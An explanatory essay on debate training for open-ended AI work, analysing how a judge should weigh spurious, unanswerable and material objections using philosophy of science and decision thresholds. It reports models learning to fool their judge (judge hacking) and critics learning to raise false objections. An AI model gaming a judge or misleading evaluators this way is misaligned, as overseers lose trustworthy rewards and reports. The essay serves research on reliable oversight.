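# Spurious and unanswerable objections to open-ended work

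## How a proposer, a critic and a judge interact in open-ended work

In debate training, one AI model (the proposer) produces a piece of work, a second (the critic) argues against it, and a judge decides whether the work stands. The verdict becomes the reward used to train both models. People can also fill any of the three roles. Researchers want the method mainly for work that no program can mark, such as a research proposal or a long report. This kind of work rests on unstated assumptions, so a critic can always find something to object to, and the judge has to decide which objections matter.

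### Why training needs a judge

Language models learn many of their skills through reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task and receives a numerical reward, and training makes well-rewarded attempts more likely. Software can compute the reward when the task is a mathematics problem with a known answer or a program that must pass a set of tests. *IdeaScientist* (2026), a paper on training AI agents to propose research, points out that a research proposal has no such directly verifiable reward.

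Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, place research tasks on a spectrum from crisp to fuzzy. A crisp task, such as proving a theorem or writing the code for an experiment, has clear evaluation criteria, so somebody can verify success and experts reliably agree on the right answer. A fuzzy (or open-ended) task, such as deciding what a paper's results imply, lacks such criteria, and reasonable experts may disagree about whether an output is good. Fuzzy tasks can still be easy to judge. Everyone recognises a picture of a bus, though few people could specify exactly what makes it one. Bowkis and colleagues reserve the term "hard to supervise" for tasks on which human judgement is systematically wrong, and they think this includes much of research. They give the example of the luminiferous aether, the supposed medium of light waves, which nineteenth-century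 physicists widely accepted without supporting evidence.

Goel, Hazra and colleagues (2025), in *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards*, say that the ideal way to evaluate a research plan is to carry it out, but that running the experiments is slow, expensive and, in medicine, often infeasible. They instead trained a model to write research plans and used a copy of the original model as the grader. For each research goal, the grader had a checklist of ten items, which another model had extracted from a published paper on the same problem. In the example they give, half of the items cover requirements stated in the goal, and the rest cover unstated ones, such as a rule for deciding when to stop revising. Machine-learning experts preferred the trained model's plans to the original model's for 70% of the goals, so a model's marks can evidently carry useful information about open-ended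 work. But this grader's checklists came from research that was already finished. A new question has no such checklist, so the judge has to find the unstated requirements some other way.

Another reason to use models as judges is the amount of text to be read. Brown-Cohen and Kenton, in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, a post about an experiment at Google DeepMind, note that a single attempt at a long task can run to millions of tokens (the word fragments that models read and write), which no human judge could read at the speed training requires. But fooling a model judge is often easier than doing the task. In every set-up they tried without a critic, the model being trained learned to fool the judge. The scores the judge gave kept rising while the true accuracy, which the researchers could measure because the tasks were mathematics problems, peaked early and then fell.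 Winning through the judge's errors instead of by being right is called judge hacking. A critic gives the judge some protection by pointing out flaws that the judge would have missed.

### One round, from proposal to reward

The idea goes back to Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*. They proposed that two AI agents each answer a question and then take turns making short statements, after which a human picks the winner. Each agent tries to maximise its own chance of winning, so one side's gain is the other's loss. The DeepMind experiment, which Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, report in full, gives the two sides different jobs. A round goes like this:

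1. The proposer reads the task and writes a solution. It can reason privately beforehand, but the others see only the finished text.
2. The critic reads the task and the solution and writes a critique, under a word limit that the researchers set at 50, 100 or 150 words.
3. In some versions the proposer then writes a rebuttal, also under a word limit.
4. The judge, a weaker model that stays fixed throughout training, reads the whole exchange and decides whether the proposer wins. The researchers draw eight separate verdicts and average them.
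5. The proposer receives the share of verdicts in its favour, *r*, and the critic receives 1 − *r*.

In debate training, the critic's reward is usually one minus the proposer's. If six of the eight verdicts favour the proposer, it receives 0.75 and the critic receives 0.25, before any penalty for breaking the word limit. When all eight verdicts would support a correct solution, a critic that concedes therefore receives nothing, while one that invents a flaw and turns two verdicts receives 0.25. The truth of an objection affects the critic's reward only through the judge, so the critic has a reason to prefer true objections only to the extent that they persuade this judge better than false ones do. Trained critics do learn to raise spurious objections, even when instructed to confirm correct work.

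Brown-Cohen and Kenton are not very worried about lying critics in principle. After training they keep only the proposer's first answer and discard the rest of the exchange, so a lying critic does no harm as long as the proposer still learns to produce correct work. They compare the critic to a defence attorney, who argues the case whatever the facts. The comparison seems right as far as it goes, but it relies entirely on the judge to reject false objections. A false objection that persuades the judge lowers the reward for good work, and the proposer learns from that reward.

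The rebuttal is the natural place to answer a false objection. In Kenton and colleagues' experiment, it gave no advantage with the standard judge, but it did help when they weakened the judge by switching off its private reasoning and limiting its answers to under fifty words. However, their standard judge could often work out the mathematics itself. In open-ended work, the judge may have no way to work out the answer independently, and the proposer may need the rebuttal to supply something it left out, so rebuttals could well have a different value there.

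### A proposal and four objections

Suppose a proposer submits a plan to test whether a new method of fine-tuning (further training an existing model on a narrower set of examples) makes language models less sycophantic. *SWAY* (Bhalla and Gligorić, 2026) defines sycophancy as the tendency to shift outputs toward the stance a user has expressed, regardless of correctness or consistency. The proposer will apply the method to one copy of a mid-sized model and leave a second copy untreated. Both copies will answer the same questions, each paired with a user's mistaken opinion. Another model, the grader, will mark whether each answer gives in to the user. If the treated copy gives in less often, the proposer will conclude that the method works on models of this size.

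The plan is invented, but real studies look much like it. *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning* (2026) includes tests of a small model before and after fine-tuning, and the results show why such a project remains hard to judge even after it has been run. On one test of 100 questions, the model's sycophancy score rose from 0.23 to 0.47 under the default prompt. Under another prompt it fell from 0.24 to zero, but both measures of accuracy fell to 0.49. These results can't settle whether a model that has stopped deferring to users but now gets about half its answers wrong is an improvement.

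A critic now raises four objections to the invented plan:

- There is only one training run, so the difference could be luck.
- The grader may be reacting to the style of the answers.
- The result may not hold for much larger models.
- There is no control group.

The single-run objection is right. Training involves random choices, fixed by a number called the seed, and changing only the seed produces a different model. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) reports three runs of one configuration whose accuracy spanned 7.7 percentage points, more than the effect of any change to data or recipe that the researchers tried. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) reports that the same fine-tuning gave a harmfulness score of 0.73 or 0.82 depending on the seed. A five-point drop in sycophancy from a single run would therefore prove little, and checking it requires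 only repeating the training with a different seed. A fifty-point drop would be harder to attribute to chance, and some measures barely change between seeds. In the first study, the language of the model's reasoning stayed the same in all three runs. Nobody can say in advance how much the sycophancy score will vary, which is a good argument for doing a few more runs.

The style objection is that the result might come from a confound, meaning a factor other than the one under study. Fine-tuning might make the treated copy format its writing more heavily, and the grader might score that formatting as firmness. In *Judging the Judges* (2026), four of five model judges strongly preferred formatted text to plain prose with identical content, choosing it in 73% to 97% of a sample of pairs, whereas two human annotators chose it 57% of the time on average. Those judges compared pairs of answers,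 which is not quite what the grader in the plan does, so the bias may or may not carry over. Stripping the formatting from the answers and grading them again would be an easy way to find out. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) recommends rewarding critics for objections like this one, which come with a check that could prove them wrong, over generic disagreement. In coding tasks, for instance, the useful critics constructed a real counterexample.

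It is fair to ask whether the result would hold for much larger models. *Beyond Social Pressure* (2026), which tests ways of reducing sycophancy, leaves the same question to future work. The only direct way to answer it is to train a much larger model, which neither side can do during a debate.

The objection about the control group is false, since the untreated copy is the control. Crude as this mistake is, it is realistic, because human reviewers make it regularly. *CoCoReviewBench* (2026) describes a reviewer who asked for information that was already in the submission. *ReviewScore* (2025) found that, in a sample of AI conference reviews, 15.2% of the weaknesses were incorrect or rested on incorrect premises, and 26.4% of the reviewers' questions were already answered in the paper.

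### Spurious, unanswerable and material

An objection is spurious if it alleges a flaw that the work does not have, or presents a trivial flaw as decisive. It is unanswerable if it cannot be settled with the evidence, time and space available in the exchange, whether or not it is right. It is material if its being right would mean that the judge ought to decide differently.

| Objection | Is it right? | Can the exchange settle it? | Is it material? |
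| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Only one training run | Yes | Yes, and more runs fix it | Yes, unless the effect is very large |
| Grader reacts to style | Unknown until someone checks | Yes, if there is room for a small test | Yes |
| May fail on much larger models | Perhaps | No | Only if the plan makes a claim about larger models |
| No control group | No | Yes, by pointing to the untreated copy | Yes |

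The objection about larger models is unanswerable and may well be correct. A judge who ignores objections the debaters cannot settle would miss a warning that may be sound, but one who rejects every proposal with an unanswered objection would reject every study of mid-sized models, including this one. Whether an objection can be answered depends as much on the rules of the exchange as on the objection itself. The proposer can answer the style objection if it can run a small test before its rebuttal, but the objection stays open if the critic speaks last and the judge sees only text.

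A true objection can be immaterial. The proposer claims only that the method works on models of the size tested, so the judge can grant that it might fail on larger ones and still approve the plan. If the proposer had promised to cure sycophancy in the largest models, the same objection would be serious. ACL Rolling Review, the reviewing service for the main computational linguistics conferences, similarly tells its reviewers that most papers would be more complete with some addition, and that its absence is a valid criticism only if the paper's argument depends on it. A critic who calls the lack of tests on larger models a fatal flaw in the narrow claim is making a spurious objection, even if everything the critic says about larger models is true. Whether an objection is material depends on what the judge is deciding and how bad a mistake would be.

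True but immaterial objections are common. In *PaperCritic*, Ryu, Cho and colleagues (2026) sorted about 23,000 criticisms of 989 papers submitted to a machine-learning conference. Human reviewers wrote about three-fifths of the criticisms, and a model wrote the rest. They called a criticism sound if its premises were correct, and substantive if it raised at least a moderate concern that a main claim or its central evidence might fail. Of the criticisms, 27.1% were both, 27.9% were sound but not substantive, and 45.0% were not sound. Slightly more than half of the sound criticisms therefore did not seriously threaten the paper. A model assigned these labels, and it agreed with three human experts about as well as they agreed with one another. That agreement was only moderate, so the exact percentages deserve some caution.

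The remaining combination is an objection that is false but would be material if it were true. Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026), in *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, asked scientists to rate the significance of a criticism only after they had found it correct. That makes sense for grading reviews, where a false criticism has no value. In debate training, false objections need a significance rating too. Suppose a critic falsely claims that a plan has no control group. Because that flaw would be fatal if it were real, the claim can change the verdict when the judge does not check the text. If it does, a plan with a control group earns no more than a plan without one, and the proposer gains nothing by including one.

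## Why an objection is always available and costly to answer

The sycophancy plan drew four objections, but a critic could easily have raised many more. The test questions might cover too few topics, the mistaken opinions might not sound like those of real users, or the software that runs the two models might contain a bug. A proposer could deal with all of these and make the remaining gaps smaller, but couldn't close every gap that the next critic might find. Philosophers of science and AI researchers separately worked out why.

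### A test never bears on one claim alone

At the start of the twentieth century the French physicist Duhem, in *Physical Theory and Experiment*, asked what a physicist learns when a prediction fails. No hypothesis yields a prediction by itself. The physicist has to combine the hypothesis *H* with auxiliary assumptions *A*₁, *A*₂, …, *A*ₙ about the instruments and the rest of physics. The reasoning then runs:

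- If *H*, *A*₁, *A*₂, …, *A*ₙ are all true, the experiment will produce the result *O*.
- The experiment does not produce *O*.
- Therefore at least one of *H*, *A*₁, *A*₂, …, *A*ₙ is false.

Logic goes no further than that. The fault may lie in the hypothesis or in any of the assumptions.

In one of Duhem's examples, F. E. Neumann had proposed that polarised light vibrates parallel to its plane of polarisation. O. Wiener worked out that, if so, a certain arrangement of beams should produce alternating dark and light bands. The bands did not appear, and Wiener concluded that Neumann was wrong. But Wiener had also assumed that the brightness of light measures the average kinetic energy of the vibration. Henri Poincaré showed that someone who assumed it measures the average potential energy instead could accept Wiener's result and keep Neumann's hypothesis.

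The sycophancy plan's results can also be explained away. If the treated copy gives in to users as often as the untreated one, the proposer can say that the training was too short or that the grader missed the improvement. If it gives in less often, a critic can attribute the difference to the grader's preference for certain formatting. Strictly, the logic above covers only failed predictions. For successful ones, Duhem argued that ruling out one explanation never proves another, because nobody can be sure of having listed them all. The physicist François Arago thought that light had to be either a stream of particles or a wave in a medium, so one experiment could decide between them. James Clerk Maxwell later showed that it could also be an electrical disturbance.

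Quine's *Two Dogmas of Empiricism* (1951) extended the argument from physics to everything people believe. It holds that a person can keep any statement by changing enough of the others, if necessary by pleading hallucination or revising the laws of logic. Philosophers often run Duhem's and Quine's positions together as the "Duhem-Quine thesis". Gillies stresses how much the two differ and suggests keeping the name for a combination of elements from both. The editors who reprinted Duhem's chapter summarise Larry Laudan's complaint that claims like Quine's turn out to be either true but innocuous or dramatic and false. A critic in a debate needs only the innocuous version, that some other assumption could be at fault, and doesn't have to show that every way of placing the blame is equally reasonable.

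Neither Quine nor Duhem thought that all the ways of reconciling a theory with contrary evidence were equally reasonable. Quine observed that people prefer to disturb their existing beliefs as little as possible and to keep their theories simple. Somebody who expects brick houses on Elm Street and sees none gives up that belief, not a belief about physics. Duhem appealed to what he called good sense. After an experiment by Léon Foucault showed that light travels more slowly in water than in air, Jean-Baptiste Biot stopped defending the particle theory, although he could have kept it without contradiction by changing some other assumption. Duhem admitted that good sense is vague, that people reach it at different times, and that vanity interferes with it, so he asked for an impartial judge. Debate training rewards each side for being partial, so the judge has to supply the good sense.

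### No list of conditions is complete

A proposer cannot prevent every objection by stating all the assumptions, because even a very simple plan has too many to list. The computer scientist McCarthy explained this problem in *Circumscription*. He wanted to give a program the common-sense knowledge that a rowboat will take people across a river. This is true only if the boat has oars and rowlocks that are unbroken and fit each other. Every added condition makes the rule harder to use, and anyone can still think of one that is missing. McCarthy called this the qualification problem.

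McCarthy illustrated this with a well-known puzzle in which three missionaries and three cannibals must cross a river in a boat that holds two, without the cannibals ever outnumbering the missionaries on either bank. The solver suggests walking upstream to a bridge, since nobody said there wasn't one. When the narrator rules out bridges, the solver proposes a helicopter, then a winged horse. After hearing the intended solution, the solver objects that the boat might leak or have no oars. The narrator fixes that too, and the solver brings up a sea monster. Each repair is sound, but the solver can always find another objection.

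McCarthy's answer was a rule of conjecture called circumscription. Roughly, the reasoner assumes that the only obstacles are those that the known facts require. Let *P*(*x*) mean "*x* prevents the crossing", and let *A*(*P*) be the known facts about the situation. For any other description Φ of the obstacles, the rule is:

*A*(Φ) ∧ ∀*x* (Φ(*x*) → *P*(*x*)) → ∀*x* (*P*(*x*) → Φ(*x*))

In words, if a description Φ that covers only some of the supposed obstacles would fit the facts equally well, then there are no obstacles beyond the ones Φ covers. When the facts are consistent with there being no obstacles, Φ can be a description that nothing satisfies, and the reasoner concludes that the boat can be used. If the reasoner then learns that the boat has a leak, it has to withdraw that conclusion, whereas in ordinary logic extra premises never cancel a conclusion.

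A judge could reasonably adopt a similar rule and presume that a plan works until the critic supplies a fact that gets in its way. The judge would then disregard "something may be wrong with the grader" but count evidence that this grader prefers formatted text. However, McCarthy cautioned that the conclusion is correct only if the reasoner has taken all the relevant facts into account. Convention guarantees this in a puzzle. A research proposal is much more like meeting these six people beside a real river, where one would treat the absence of a bridge as a hypothesis and perhaps go and look.

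### Which doubts need an answer

In *Some Consequences of Four Incapacities* (1868), the American philosopher Peirce attacked René Descartes's advice to begin by doubting everything. Peirce thought that people can only pretend to do this, and that those who come to doubt an old belief have a positive reason to doubt it. In a draft written a few years later, he added that turning a statement into a question isn't enough to start an inquiry, because "There must be a real and living doubt". By that standard, "The software cuts off long answers before the grader sees them" is an objection to the sycophancy plan if the critic has a reason to believe it, but "Might the software contain a bug?" is not yet one.

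In *On Certainty*, Wittgenstein (1969) notes that somebody who doubts that there is a hand in front of them can look closer, and he considers this possibility of satisfying oneself essential to the practice of doubting. He then imagines a philosopher who looks, agrees that the practical doubt has gone, and insists on a further doubt behind it. Some unanswerable objections work in this way. A critic objects that formatting influenced the grades, the proposer strips the formatting and grades the answers again, and the critic replies that the real worry was some subtler feature of style.

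Asking for grounds rules out the laziest objections but doesn't settle harder cases. Peirce's test depends on whether the doubter is sincere, and a critic rewarded for winning will write the same objection whether or not it has a doubt. Peirce also said that an author should start to doubt a theory when disciplined and candid minds have examined and rejected it, but a trained critic has no incentive to be candid, even if it is disciplined. The judge therefore has to look at the grounds themselves, which come in degrees. For example, there is a general reason to worry that a method will fail on larger models, since methods do sometimes stop working at a new scale, but perhaps no specific reason to expect it of this method. A doubt without grounds can also turn out to be true. Wittgenstein found no grounds for doubting that he had a brain, but immediately added that surgeons might conceivably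 open his skull and find it empty. Proposers need grounds too. Wittgenstein also insisted that saying "I know" proves nothing, so a proposer can't meet the style objection by declaring that the grader is reliable.

*Elusive Knowledge* (Lewis, 1996) gives a more detailed account of which possibilities a person may set aside. By Lewis's definition, a person knows that *P* if their evidence eliminates every possibility in which *P* is false, except those that we are properly ignoring. Most of the paper is about when it is proper to ignore a possibility.

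Under some of Lewis's rules, a person may not properly ignore what is actually the case, any possibility they believe or ought to believe to a sufficient degree, or any possibility that closely resembles one they can't ignore. When a mistake would be disastrous, even a low degree of belief may be sufficient. Other rules let people presume that a sample is representative, that memory and testimony are reliable, and that whatever everybody around them takes for granted is true, until something defeats the presumption. In Lewis's example of a murder trial, the jurors may ignore the possibility that a marvellously trained dog fired the fatal shot, unless the victim's mortal enemy was the world's greatest dog-trainer.

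There is reason to take the style objection seriously because model judges are known to prefer formatted text. The judge may presume that the test questions are representative until the critic points out, for example, that they all come from one geography quiz. The definition also does not require the proposer to rule out failure on larger models, since the claim about mid-sized models would still be true.

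Under Lewis's last rule, a possibility that people are attending to is not one they are ignoring, so merely mentioning it makes it relevant. If a judge applied this rule to verdicts, the critic would win every debate. Lewis recognised the problem and discussed a defence lawyer who raises a far-fetched possibility in front of a jury. He thought the jurors may have good reason to bend the rules of cooperative conversation and ignore it, because their main concern is how strongly to believe in the defendant's guilt and whether to convict, rather than whether they can truly be said to know. He also considered opponents who would change "are properly ignoring" to "could properly have ignored", so that mentioning a possibility would not by itself make it relevant. Lewis called this a standoff. For a judge in a debate, the opponents' wording seems clearly better, since the judge has to reach a verdict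 but doesn't have to claim knowledge.

The judge still has a decision to make. The rule about what is true depends on facts the judge may not have, and the rule about belief depends on how bad a mistake would be. Two careful judges could set the threshold for belief differently and reach opposite verdicts on the same objection.

### Why answering costs more than objecting

A critic can say in one sentence that the method may fail on much larger models. Answering requires someone to fine-tune a much larger model and grade its responses. If the model is a hundred times the size and the training examples are the same, that takes roughly a hundred times the computation. Part of this imbalance comes from the work of producing evidence, but limits on space and the critic's choice of target can each create an imbalance even when producing evidence takes no work.

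Describing a possibility requires only words, whereas ruling it out may require an experiment. Arago had the idea of comparing the speed of light in air and in water, but nobody could carry out his procedure until Foucault redesigned it. Whichever side needs only to point out that something might be so has the easier job, and that side is sometimes the defender of a theory rather than its critic. As Duhem tells it, Biot preserved the particle theory of light by adding one correction after another, while his opponent Augustin Fresnel had to keep producing new experiments.

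A word limit favors the critic when an objection is shorter than its reply. If an objection takes 15 words, an adequate reply takes 50, and each side has 150, the critic can raise ten objections and the proposer can answer only three. This holds even if all ten are false and the proposal already answers them. Pointing to the untreated copy as the control requires no new experiment, but it still takes words. A longer rebuttal would solve this problem, but it would not supply the missing experiment on larger models. Lengthening the proposal in advance works less well, because a fully qualified plan becomes as unusable as McCarthy's fully qualified rule about boats, and each extra sentence gives the critic something else to attack.

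A critic chooses what to attack after the proposer has committed to a text. Suppose a plan depends on 40 assumptions, and the proposer has a 95% chance of dealing adequately with each one, independently of the others. The chance of dealing adequately with all 40 is 0.95⁴⁰, or about 13%, so a critic who reads the plan closely will find a gap about 87% of the time. A critic who had to name one assumption before reading the plan would find a gap only 5% of the time. Even if the proposer's chance were 99% for each assumption, about a third of plans would still have a gap. The exact figures mean little, because real assumptions are not independent and most gaps are harmless, but they illustrate how a critic can usually find something to object to in work that is nearly all good.

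Peirce's advice to philosophers reduces this last advantage. He wanted them to build arguments like a cable of many slender fibres instead of a chain, which is only as strong as its weakest link. If the sycophancy plan used a second grader of a different kind and had people mark a sample of the answers, the style objection would undermine one source of evidence and leave the others intact, but someone would have to collect the extra evidence.

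An objection can also take more work to make than to answer. A critic may spend hours reading code to find a real bug that the proposer fixes in a minute. Which side should do the work of gathering evidence depends on the rules of the exchange.

### What an objection tells the judge

Since a critic can object to anything, the judge needs to know how much the existence of an objection should count. That depends on how often the critic objects to flawed work compared with sound work. The ratio of the two rates is the likelihood ratio, and Bayes' rule gives the effect on the judge's opinion:

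odds of a flaw after the objection = odds of a flaw before it × (rate of objecting to flawed work ÷ rate of objecting to sound work)

Suppose a judge initially thinks a proposal is equally likely to be flawed or sound. If a critic objects to 98% of flawed proposals and 95% of sound ones, the ratio of the two rates is 1.03, and an objection raises the judge's probability that the proposal is flawed from 50% to about 51%. If another critic objects to 70% of flawed proposals and 10% of sound ones, the ratio is 7, and an objection raises that probability from 50% to 87.5%.

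| | Critic that objects to nearly everything | Selective critic |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Objects to flawed proposals | 98% | 70% |
| Objects to sound proposals | 95% | 10% |
| Chance of a flaw after an objection | about 51% | 87.5% |
| Chance of a flaw if the critic stays silent | about 29% | 25% |
| Correct verdicts if the judge rejects whenever the critic objects | 51.5% | 80% |

The first critic catches more of the flawed proposals, so anyone who counted only missed flaws would prefer it. But it catches them by objecting to almost every proposal, sound or flawed. Its silence would be quite informative, but it is silent about only 3.5% of proposals. How much an objection tells us also depends on how common flaws are. If only one proposal in ten is flawed, an objection from the selective critic raises the chance of a flaw from 10% to about 44%, so the proposal is still more likely to be sound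 than not.

The judge needs only the critic's track record on work whose quality somebody later established, not a separate probability for every possible flaw. Even that record is hard to get for open-ended work. McCarthy doubted that probabilities could deal with his sea monster, because people settle on the normal reading of a situation before such possibilities occur to them.

In debate training, the critic earns nothing by conceding to a unanimous judge, so it is under pressure to object every time. Once it does, the ratio is exactly 1 and the mere fact of an objection carries no information. The content of the objection can still be very informative. Suppose the critic that objects to nearly everything identifies a specific defect that the judge can confirm in the text in 60% of flawed proposals, and appears to do so in 3% of sound ones. Its other objections are generic complaints,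 which it makes about 38% of flawed proposals and 92% of sound ones. A specific defect raises the chance of a flaw from 50% to about 95%, while a generic complaint lowers it to about 29%. A weak objection from a capable critic is mild evidence that the work is good, because the critic searched for a stronger objection and didn't find one.

These numbers are invented, and they assume a critic that uses a strong objection whenever it has one. They would also change during training. If generic complaints stop working, the critic has an incentive to make them look specific, and the judge's 3% error rate on sound work will rise unless the judge actually checks the complaints.

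### When the unstated assumption is the flaw

A judge cannot dismiss every complaint about what a proposal leaves unsaid, because some unstated assumptions are false and make the conclusion unsound. Peirce describes a cholera patient who was cold, livid and without a perceptible pulse. A physician bled him copiously, and the next morning he was well enough to be up and about. Peirce accepts this as fair evidence that bleeding helps, provided that nothing else is known. But if cholera patients often recover suddenly, and the physician knew of a hundred other trials of the remedy without reporting the results, the inference is worthless, even if every word of the original report is true.

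General agreement doesn't make an assumption safe either. Duhem notes that for thousands of years, nothing in optics seemed more certain than that light travels in straight lines through a uniform medium. Surveyors and carpenters used light to decide what counted as straight. Francesco Grimaldi observed light spreading at the edges of objects, but physicists long attributed this to some source of error. They made rapid progress once they gave up the principle. A critic who had questioned it earlier would have been right, but would have sounded much like McCarthy's puzzle-solver with his sea monster.

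A modern counterpart to the physician's silence would be the sycophancy proposer carrying out the plan twenty times and reporting only the run with the largest improvement. If a useless method has a 5% chance of looking effective in any one run, it has a 64% chance of looking effective in at least one of the twenty. A critic who asks how many runs the proposer discarded may have no particular grounds for suspicion, and could ask the same about any experiment. The judge can't find the answer in the text, but in this case the true answer would be reason enough to reject the proposal.

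## How a judge can tell whether an objection matters

A critic can ask in one sentence how many runs a proposer discarded, and the judge must then decide whether and how to respond. The judge's response should depend on how likely the worry is to be correct, how much it would damage the work if correct, and what the judge would choose instead. A judge who can put a number on each of these can work out when an objection justifies rejection.

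### The rejection threshold

Suppose the judge must either accept a proposal or turn it down in favour of the best alternative, which might be a rival proposal or simply keeping the money. An objection attacks one assumption behind the proposal. Let

- *V*₁ be the value of the work if the assumption holds,
- *V*₀ be its value if the assumption fails,
- *U* be the value of the best alternative, and
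- *p* be the probability that the assumption fails.

On average, accepting is worth (1 − *p*)*V*₁ + *pV*₀. The judge should reject when this is less than *U*, which happens when *p* is greater than

*p*\* = (*V*₁ − *U*) ÷ (*V*₁ − *V*₀)

The numerator is the proposal's lead over the alternative if the assumption holds, and the denominator is what the work loses if it doesn't.

If *V*₁ = 10, *V*₀ = 1 and *U* = 6, the threshold is 4/9, or about 0.44. Suppose the judge initially put *p* at 0.1 and a good objection raises it to 0.2. The expected value of accepting then falls from 9.1 to 8.2. The critic has shown that the proposal is worth less than the judge thought, but its expected value is still well above 6, so rejecting it would be a mistake.

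In these terms, an objection is material if *V*₀ is less than *U*. If *V*₀ is greater than *U*, the judge should accept the work even when certain that the assumption fails. A material objection may still be too unlikely to be right to justify rejection. Judges can also assess materiality without numbers, for instance by comparing a claim with the same claim plus the objection, as one debate rule requires.

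People easily forget about *U*. A judge with no alternative in mind may compare the proposal with a flawless version of itself. That amounts to setting *U* equal to *V*₁, which lowers the threshold to zero, so an objection with any chance of being right succeeds. The same objection can also justify rejecting a proposal in a strong field but not in a weak one.

### Ignore, test first or reject

Before deciding, the judge may be able to have someone check the assumption. Suppose *p* is 0.2 and the check is decisive. The judge can then accept the proposal if the assumption holds and switch to the alternative if it fails. This strategy is worth 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 6 = 9.2 on average, 1.0 more than accepting the proposal unchecked, so the check is worth up to 1.0.

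In general, a decisive check is worth *p*(*U* − *V*₀) to a judge who would otherwise accept, and (1 − *p*)(*V*₁ − *U*) to one who would otherwise reject. If the check costs *c*, the judge should test first when

*c* ÷ (*U* − *V*₀) < *p* < 1 − *c* ÷ (*V*₁ − *U*)

With the same values and a check that costs 0.5, the judge should ignore the objection if *p* is below 0.1, run the check if *p* is between 0.1 and 0.875, and reject the work without checking if *p* is higher. The middle range narrows as the cost of the check rises, and disappears once the cost exceeds about 2.2. The judge must then decide by comparing *p* with *p*\* alone. An unanswerable objection has to be judged the same way, so the proposer's failure to answer it is not in itself a reason to reject the work.

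Doctors face the same choice. Pauker and Kassirer (1980), in *The Threshold Approach to Clinical Decision Making*, derived two thresholds for the probability that a patient has a disease. The doctor should withhold treatment below the lower threshold, treat without further tests above the higher one, and test and act on the result in between. Both thresholds depend on the test's reliability and risks and on the treatment's benefits and risks.

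The reliability of a check matters for research proposals too. Suppose a check misses 20% of real flaws and raises a false alarm on about 10% of sound plans. At *p* = 0.2 it is worth 0.48, while a perfect check would be worth 1.0. A check is worth nothing if every possible result would leave *p* on the same side of *p*\*. A critic who demands another experiment should therefore be able to name a result that would change the verdict.

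### Verdicts on the sycophancy plan

The table applies this to the four objections to the plan for making language models less sycophantic, again with *V*₁ = 10 and *U* = 6. The other values are invented too, but the comparisons between them are reasonable.

| Objection | Value of the plan if the objection is right | Rejection threshold | Judge's estimate of *p* | Verdict |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
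| Only one training run | 1, or 9 with extra runs | 0.44, or none with extra runs | 0.4 | Approve with extra runs |
| Grader reacts to style | 1 | 0.44 | 0.3 | Test first |
| May fail on much larger models | 8 | None | 0.6 | Ignore |
| No control group | 1 | 0.44 | 0, after reading the plan | Ignore |

The style objection is the one most clearly worth testing. Checking the grader is worth up to 0.3 × 5 = 1.5, which far outweighs the effort of regrading some answers without their formatting.

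For the single-run objection, amending the plan to include more runs is better than any of the three verdicts. With a 40% chance that one run would mislead, the plan as written is worth 6.4, barely more than the alternative. If the extra runs solve the problem but lower the plan's value by 1, the amended plan is worth 9. When a flaw is this easy to repair, *V*₀ should be the value of the repaired work, so there is no reason to reject it.

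For the objection about larger models, *V*₀ is 8 because the plan makes no claims about them. The formula then gives a threshold of 2, which no probability can reach. If the plan did make a claim about larger models, *V*₀ might be 1, and an estimated probability of 0.6 would be enough to reject the plan unless someone could easily test the claim.

A judge can settle the control-group objection with very little effort by reading the plan. A judge who doesn't read it and puts *p* at 0.5 rejects a sound plan. The question about discarded runs also takes little effort to settle once the proposer has results, and a reliable answer is worth 0.5 even at *p* = 0.1. A complete log of the runs would be more reliable than the proposer's word.

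### Small doubts add up

A judge who applies the threshold to each objection separately could dismiss all of them and accept a plan that probably won't work. If a plan rests on ten independent assumptions, each with a 95% chance of holding, the chance that they all hold is only about 60%. If the plan is worth 10 when they all hold and 1 otherwise, its expected value is about 6.4. With twelve such assumptions, its expected value is about 5.9 and the judge should reject it, even though each assumption has only a 5% chance of failing.

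Engineers meet this problem in safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough to use. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) examines a small fragment of a safety case about AI-enabled cyberattacks, with seven components that all had to hold. Reaching 95% confidence in the fragment required about 99.3% confidence in each component. With illustrative values between 60% and 90% for the components, overall confidence fell to about 17%.

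Barrett and colleagues also tried a more cautious method, which adds up the doubts about the components and subtracts the total from 1. With the illustrative values, the doubts came to 1.5, so the method guaranteed no confidence. The sum is exact only when no two components can fail together, though they wrongly describe it as exact when the doubts are independent. Otherwise it overstates the chance that something fails. For the ten assumptions above, the sum is 50%, but the chance that at least one fails is 40%.

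The threshold formula can account for several doubts at once if *V*₁ already allows for the others. If nine other assumptions each have a 95% chance of holding, the plan is worth only about 6.7 even if the tenth holds, and the threshold for the tenth is about 0.12 instead of 0.44. An objection that raises the tenth's probability of failure from 0.05 to 0.15 should then lead the judge to reject the plan, though it wouldn't have if the other nine were certain.

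The complaint is right, but it doesn't condemn every long proposal. Most failures would not reduce a plan's value to 1. For example, if the test questions covered too few topics, the proposer could still make a narrower claim. The alternative has unstated assumptions too, so a judge who discounts the proposal for every doubt but takes the alternative at face value will choose badly.

Adding up doubts can also reward proposers for disclosing less. As Barrett and colleagues point out, each new claim with any uncertainty lowers the calculated confidence, so a more thorough safety case tends to score worse. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) observe in *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases* that deleting a branch of the argument along with its evidence raises the calculated confidence, at least until someone reassesses what remains. A judge who multiplies together only the doubts a proposer admits to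 will score a proposer who lists five assumptions above one who lists ten, even if both plans depend on the same ten.

### Objections that share a cause

The 60% figure depends on the assumptions being independent. If all ten held or failed together, perhaps because they all depended on the grader working, the chance that all of them hold would be 95%. This kind of correlation helps a plan that needs all its assumptions to hold.

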